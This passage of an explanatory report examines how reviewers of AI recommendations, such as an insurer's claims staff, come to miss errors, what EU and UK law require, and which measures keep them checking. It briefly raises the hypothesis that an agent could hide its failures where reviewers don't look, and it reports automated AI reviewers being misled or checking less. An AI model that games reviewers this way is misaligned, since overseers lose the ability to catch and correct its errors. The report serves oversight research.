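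Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed. It also covered only a few months. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi propose comparing doctors who lose access to the AI with others who never had it, which would give stronger evidence.

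The finding matters for oversight because the AI sometimes fails to mark a growth, and the doctor then has to find it herself. If doctors find a fifth fewer adenomas without help, they probably also miss more of those the AI overlooks, though the study did not measure this directly. Patients may still be better off overall, since most randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is running.

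People who learn a job with AI, such as the hotline workers Allegheny County hired after it introduced its risk score, may never acquire the skill.

### Faults that developers hear about later

Developers learn about many faults from operators' disputes, so a lower catch rate also delays repairs. Suppose the faulty floor rule makes 1% of the insurer's recommendations wrong, and the developers investigate after five overrides that give the same reason. The investigation would start after about 670 claims on average if reviewers catch 75% of these errors, but after 2,000 if they catch 25%.

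More errors pass during the longer wait, and a larger share of the errors passes too. If the developers need k overrides before they act, the number of errors that pass in the meantime is about

k × (1 − h) / h.

If developers repair a fault after reviewers have caught five errors (k = 5), reviewers miss on average fewer than 2 errors before the repair at a catch rate of 75%, and 15 at a catch rate of 25%. Cutting the catch rate to a third therefore lets through about nine times as many errors. If reviewers correct the amounts without giving a reason, the developers may not find the fault at all.

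Developers can also look for faults in aggregate data, as Gaube and colleagues note. This can reveal a sudden change, such as a jump in refused floor claims. It is less likely to reveal a rule that has been wrong from the start, because such a rule causes no change in the figures.

### Approvals reused as training data

Unnoticed errors can also make the AI worse if its developers train it on reviewers' decisions. Suppose the system writes some recommendations in a plain style and others in a polished style, and 8% of each are wrong. Reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the plain recommendations but only 25% of those in the polished ones, because the polished ones look finished. With the same false-dispute rates as before, reviewers approve 92.2% of the plain recommendations and 96.5% of the polished ones.

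Training that rewards approval would favour polished recommendations, although they are no more accurate than plain ones. Reviewers would approve them as often as plain ones even if almost 27% of them were wrong. As more recommendations become polished, reviewers catch an even smaller share of all errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that this feedback loop can arise without developers intending it. An agent that can predict which parts of its work a reviewer won't inspect could even confine its failures to those parts. This remains a hypothesis about deployed systems. Developers can avoid the loop by training on confirmed outcomes, such as what the plumber found, instead of on approvals.

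### The argument that overseeing agents degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, combines these effects into a broader argument that starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing. They are then least prepared to take over in rare and difficult situations, when they are needed most.

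Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, so people take shortcuts, such as treating fluent text or citations as a sign of accuracy, or assuming that the agent will follow its plan exactly. These shortcuts give them less practice in looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, which oversight requires. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight.

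Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI rather than oversee it. The paper cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Someone who has a model write her essay gets little practice in finding the model's mistakes, while a reviewer who compares every recommendation with the photographs may keep or even improve her skills. The argument for skill loss is stronger for operators who mostly click "Approve", and the authors note that people who work with agents are usually both users and overseers.

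Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions. To judge whether an action is safe, she has to follow a plan with many steps while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people rarely study them closely and the explanations can be wrong.

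Another reply is that people can oversee a system without approving every step, as long as they can intervene. An earlier definition of oversight by Gaube and colleagues supports this view. It requires people to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and the quality of their oversight depends on how much it reduces harm. A developer who lets an agent work and stops it when something goes wrong can meet this definition without approving any commands.

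This addresses approval fatigue well, but only partly addresses the loss of skill. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer can intervene only if she understands the system well enough to recognise when she should. A stop button doesn't help someone who can no longer tell that the agent is making a mistake, or who notices only after it has deleted files. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, rather than require approval of every step. The remaining disagreement is whether people who rarely intervene will still know when they should.

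### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also focuses on the ability to intervene. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some uses in policing and border control are exempt.

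Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists several that bear on disputes:

- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must monitor the system and, where relevant, inform its provider about how it performs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use.
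- They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

Neither article sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors or dispute outputs. An insurer's reviewers could therefore have training, authority and a working override button and still miss most errors. It is debatable whether this counts as effective oversight under Article 14.

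Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
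| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The burst pipe system probably would not count as high-risk, because the insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

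An employee's signature on the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily take a case outside Article 22. The court did not say how often a bank must follow the score before it counts as drawing strongly on the score. A bank that almost never departs from the scores will find it harder to argue that its staff decide independently.

### How regulators test for meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now automate more decisions if they provide safeguards. The rules apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so which decisions they cover depends on what counts as meaningful.

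The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft that the regulator opened for consultation in March, explains how organisations can tell whether the new rules cover them. According to an article on the legal website Chambers, employers must ensure that a person is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change it. A reviewer who sees claims only after the insurer has paid them would fail this test, and one whose manager forbids overrides probably would too.

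The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. These employers may not be typical, but the finding suggests that having a recruiter in the process often makes little difference.

The EDPS's test is whether the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This is closer to what matters but harder to apply, because logs rarely record why someone agreed.

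### What a log with almost no disputes can prove

Suppose an auditor finds 20 disputes among 10,000 outputs at the insurer, a dispute rate of 0.2%. Even if all 20 were justified, reviewers caught errors in only 0.2% of outputs, so

e × h ≤ 0.2%.

The log therefore means that either the AI is almost always right or the reviewers miss most of its errors. A second measurement can show which. If re-review finds that 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong, the reviewers caught at most 10% of the errors. If reviewers catch 75% of deliberately planted errors, the AI's error rate is at most about 0.3%.

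The log can also show some simpler facts. A single override that changed a payment shows that the override button worked at least once. A reviewer who approved a 12-page claim after eight seconds almost certainly didn't read it while it was on screen.

But the number of disputes alone can't prove that human involvement was meaningful or that it was missing. To show that its reviewers decide independently, the insurer would need other evidence, such as the amounts reviewers enter before seeing the AI's recommendation.

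The insurer also needs to keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum set by Article 26. Otherwise, it can't show whether a reviewer who disputes nothing today disputed more a year ago.

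## Ways to keep reviewers questioning, and how well they work

An insurer whose reviewers miss too many errors can choose from many remedies, but researchers have tested few of them on people who review AI outputs for a living. The remedy also has to fit the cause. If reviewers can't open an old invoice they need, prompting them to think critically won't help. Nor will giving more time to a reviewer who fears blame for overriding the AI.

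### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the system's recommendation of €2,400 before she looks at the photographs may look for reasons why it is right. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards the first figure. To prevent it, the system can hide its recommendation until she has entered her own amount, then show both and let her change hers. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a design that makes people think before they accept an output.

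In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. In the other designs, they saw it immediately with an explanation.

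| | Right choice, all questions | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on the same questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion may be no better than having to wait for it.

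Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, but people did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right (about 67% accuracy, compared with 72% without forcing). If that difference is real, forcing leads to more correct decisions only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. At the insurer's 5% error rate, it would lead to fewer, though it could still be worthwhile if missing an error does far more harm than disputing a correct output.

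Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before they saw an AI's assessment. After seeing it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, some people abandoned correct answers they had already recorded, and accuracy fell by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students.

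### Heart sounds and an AI that gradually fails

The most direct test of whether judging first helps people notice a failing AI is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

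The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could listen again and change their answer.

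Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Those who had judged first caught 52%, and the others caught 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that judging first helped.

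The answers people gave before seeing the AI's recommendation stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness can't explain this group's decline. They lost accuracy by switching to the AI's wrong answers. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

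An AI used at work rarely drops from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. The participants couldn't examine a patient or consult other records, and nearly half had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The last block also combined two faults, so the study can't show how people would have responded to either alone.

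Judging first may still be useful because it could preserve diagnostic skill, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, and it gives the insurer the independent judgements it needs to measure reliance. If entering an amount takes a minute, judging first costs €1,000 per 1,000 claims, or €50 if reviewers do it for one claim in 20.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations can make an AI's answer easier to check. In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise describes people weighing effort against benefit when they choose whether to engage with an explanation, and reports that explanations that are easy to understand reduce overreliance.

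Suppose the insurance system cuts checking time from four minutes to one by highlighting the floor's age in the file. A check that finds 80% of €500 errors then saves more than it costs whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%, instead of 1%. By the rule for learned trust, a reviewer who sees no errors would keep checking for 399 outputs instead of 99.

A long explanation, like GPT-4's replies to the consultants, can have the opposite effect because it gives the reviewer more to check. In the meal experiment, the group that followed 64% of the wrong suggestions had seen explanations. A highlighted line can also mislead, because a reviewer who looks only at the evidence the system selected won't find the duplicate invoice it overlooked.

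A confidence display shows reviewers where to look first. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to the explanation when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators but did not test them. People can also misuse an accurate signal, like the radiologists who became less accurate when their AI was uncertain.

Before showing reviewers the system's confidence scores, the insurer should compare the scores with outcomes on past claims that someone has independently re-reviewed. If 30% of the recommendations labelled "90% certain" turn out to be wrong, showing the scores will discourage worthwhile checks.

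### Asking for a reason to accept

The insurer could make accepting and overriding equally demanding by requiring an explanation for both, but reviewers accept much more often than they override. A reviewer who accepts 112 of 120 claims a day would spend 168 minutes explaining those acceptances at 90 seconds each, more than a third of her working day.

| What the insurer asks for | Extra time per day |
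|---|---|
| A written reason for every acceptance | 168 minutes |
| A choice from a list for every acceptance | 19 minutes |
| A written reason for one acceptance in 20, chosen at random | 8 minutes |

Reviewers asked for a reason each time would soon repeat the same one. A question about the particular claim, such as "Which photograph shows the condition of the floor?", is harder to answer by habit. For high-stakes decisions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes asking more generally what assumption the approval rests on. Someone also has to read the answers, because people check more when they expect feedback on their own performance.

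The insurer could instead make overriding quicker. In the earlier example, an override took 180 seconds, including 90 for the explanation and 60 for correcting the letter. If the system corrected the letter automatically and required an explanation for only a sample of overrides, most overrides would take 30 seconds. The developers would get fewer explanations, so the insurer should still ask for one whenever a new kind of error appears.

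No published experiment seems to have tested whether requiring reviewers to explain why they accept an AI output helps them catch more errors. The requirement could make them dispute more outputs whether or not those outputs are wrong. A trial would therefore have to measure how often reviewers dispute correct outputs as well as the share of errors they catch, and run long enough for them to develop stock explanations.

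### Planted errors with feedback

Reviewers rarely find out what they missed, and rare errors are easy to miss. Planted errors can help with both problems if reviewers get immediate feedback. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, note that airport X-ray machines give screeners feedback both when they find a projected threat and when they miss one. At the insurer, a reviewer who accepts a planted duplicate could immediately see the two invoices side by side.

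*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in a laboratory. Students searched screens full of letters for a T or an O, and only one screen in ten contained either. In one round, the researchers added 50 screens that contained a target to the 250 ordinary ones. In an experiment with 81 students, one letter appeared on 80% of the added screens and the other on 20%.

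| Target | Found without planted screens | Found with planted screens |
|---|---|---|
| The letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |

These rates cover only the ordinary screens. The second increase could be due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students had not just started to answer "yes" more often. In a further experiment with eye tracking, students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had encountered most often, which may explain why the benefit was selective. Reviewers at an insurer that plants only wrong amounts may therefore learn to look at amounts but continue to overlook missing documents.

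Planting also worked without feedback, but only for the frequently planted letter. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because without it a student who misses a planted target never learns it was there. They also list methods that failed to help people find rare targets in other studies, such as making them wait before answering or showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

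There is less evidence from workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted projected threats compared with airports that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. For AI, the closest test is the Berlin experiment, in which students who saw a wrong diagnosis early checked later ones more thoroughly. No one yet knows whether regular feedback keeps reviewers alert to AI errors for months.

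Planting test cases costs little compared with most other measures. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that airports project images of threats onto the X-rays of about 1% to 4% of bags. If the insurer planted cases at a rate of 2% of claims and each check cost €4, it would pay €80 per 1,000 claims, plus the cost of preparing realistic cases. But the students saw a planted target on one screen in six, so a rate of 2% may have a weaker effect.

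### Breaks, volume limits and practice without the AI

The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a ten-minute break or rotate to another task. Buser tested whether this limit is needed in a laboratory study of 71 professional screeners, who examined images for an hour in total, either without a pause or with a break after every 20 minutes. Breaks did not affect how well they detected threats, but screeners without breaks reported more distress.

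In a four-month field study, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time and chose to stop after an average of 35. The share of projected threats they found fell over a session only when they handled many images per minute. They could stop when they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the decline. Still, the results suggest an insurer worried about fatigue should first look at how many claims its reviewers handle per hour.

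Rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, might also counter boredom and the loss of skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests this but does not test how it affects the catch rate. However, a reviewer who moves from burst pipes to car accidents every week gets less practice at judging floors.

To keep their skills, reviewers could handle one claim in 40, or three a day, without an AI recommendation. If an unaided claim takes 12 minutes instead of 4, this adds 24 minutes to a reviewer's day. The system can still produce a recommendation and hide it, so that someone can later compare it with the reviewer's decision and see whether the reviewer could manage without the AI.

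Withholding some recommendations may also change how people treat the rest. In an experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other received advice on all but some randomly chosen decisions. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did get and slowed the decline in their acceptance over time. People who rated their expertise low tended to accept less of the advice they got when some was withheld.

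Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to a lighter mental load, because experts less often had to reconcile the AI's view with their own. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement, but the experiment doesn't show whether the experts would still have rejected bad advice. At the insurer, withholding some recommendations looks most promising for veterans who dispute too many correct ones. It might backfire with newcomers.

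### Fewer decisions, with an automated reviewer for the rest

Asking people to decide less often can protect their attention. Herrmann argues that users should not have to monitor an AI in detail or intervene routinely, and that making them permanently suspicious creates needless work and worsens results. If the insurance system handles a claim in 20 steps, a reviewer could examine its plan and the final payment, while a second AI checks routine steps, such as requesting a document, and passes doubtful ones to her.

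OpenAI uses this arrangement for its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example of 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. In four of the seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three reached the user. A person can read three requests carefully, but hardly 720. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated reviewer also blocked far more of them than the human testers refused.

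The main objection to an automated reviewer is that it only moves the user's trust to another AI. It is as hard to judge an automated reviewer's care from a 99% approval rate as it is to judge a person's. The user sees so few actions that she gets little practice in judging them and may not notice when the reviewer starts to miss problems. If both AIs have the same weakness, the second will approve the first's mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could be misled into approving commands in some cases, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

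An AI reviewer can also check less when it is told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI checked financial summaries that another AI had drafted. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3%, though it was actually 30%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. An insurer that tells its automated reviewer that the claims system is reliable could cause the same complacency it wants to avoid in people.

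But an automated reviewer is much easier to test than a person. The insurer can run thousands of planted errors through it after every update, which would tire a person and interrupt their work. Good results justify trusting it only on the kinds of error tested. To check for other kinds, people need to re-review a random sample of the steps it approved, including those that looked harmless.

The arrangement also depends on people reading the plans they still have to approve. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

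People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs. The difference was significant compared with people who considered changed steps, but not compared with people who did no exercise. The paper's abstract still calls the assumptions exercise the most effective at reducing overreliance. In one of the paper's statistical models, the exercise is associated with less accurate feedback, contrary to the raw scores. Participants found the question about changed steps more helpful, so the insurer shouldn't choose a prompt by asking reviewers which one they like.

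### A choice for the claims team

The usage log and the results of planted errors can narrow down why the insurer's reviewers miss errors, which helps in choosing the measure to try first.

| What the records show | Likely reason | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss errors without opening the relevant file | Checking takes too long or seems pointless | Show the evidence beside the recommendation |
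| They open the file and still miss the error | They look without seeing, or are in a hurry | Fewer claims per hour, or a question about the evidence |
| They query a wrong output and then accept it | Overriding takes effort or risks blame | A shorter form and equal treatment of both kinds of mistake |
| They catch common errors but miss rare ones | They don't expect the rare ones | Planted errors of the rare kind, with feedback |
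| They dispute many correct outputs | They distrust the AI or overrate themselves | Feedback on false disputes |
| The AI's error rate is below 1% | Checking everything no longer pays | Checks on a random sample |

Suppose the team handles 10,000 claims a month. After re-review, it estimates that 200 recommendations misjudge a floor and 100 overlook a duplicate invoice. In tests with planted errors, reviewers catch 75% of the floor errors but only 20% of the duplicates. At those rates, 50 floor errors and 80 duplicates pass each month, which costs €65,000 at €500 each. Reviewers who missed a planted duplicate had opened the earlier claim only one time in ten, according to the log.

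The next table compares four measures for catching duplicates. The 28% catch rate is based on the increase of about eight points in the letter experiment, and the other catch rates are guesses.

| Measure | Cost | Catch rate for duplicates | Extra errors caught per month | Monthly saving before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers enter their own amount first | €10,000 a month | 20% | 0 | €0 |
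| Planted duplicates with feedback | €800 a month plus preparation | 28% | 8 | €4,000 |
| Earlier invoices shown beside the new one | A change to the screen | 60% | 40 | €20,000 |
| Software that compares invoices | A new program | 90% | 70 | €35,000 |

Having reviewers enter an amount first wouldn't help here, because they can judge the damage correctly and still not know that the insurer has already paid for it. Comparing invoices takes no judgement, so the insurer should have software do it. The insurer should also keep planting some duplicates with altered invoice numbers, because the software may miss these and reviewers may stop looking for them once they know the software is checking.

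People still have to catch the floor errors. Suppose reviewers who missed the planted errors had usually opened the photographs, and most of the misses came after the 100th claim of the day. The insurer could then lower the daily number of claims from 120 to 100. Reviewers would spend 4.8 minutes on each claim instead of 4, which would cost the insurer €8,000 a month. To cover that cost, they would have to catch 16 more floor errors a month, raising the catch rate from 75% to 83%.

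The insurer can find out by making the change for a randomly chosen half of the team. To detect a rise from 75% to 83% reliably, it needs about 400 planted floor errors in each half. If 2% of the claims reviewers see are planted floor errors, collecting that many will take about four months. The insurer should also compare false disputes in the two halves, since reviewers with more time may find more reasons to object to correct recommendations.
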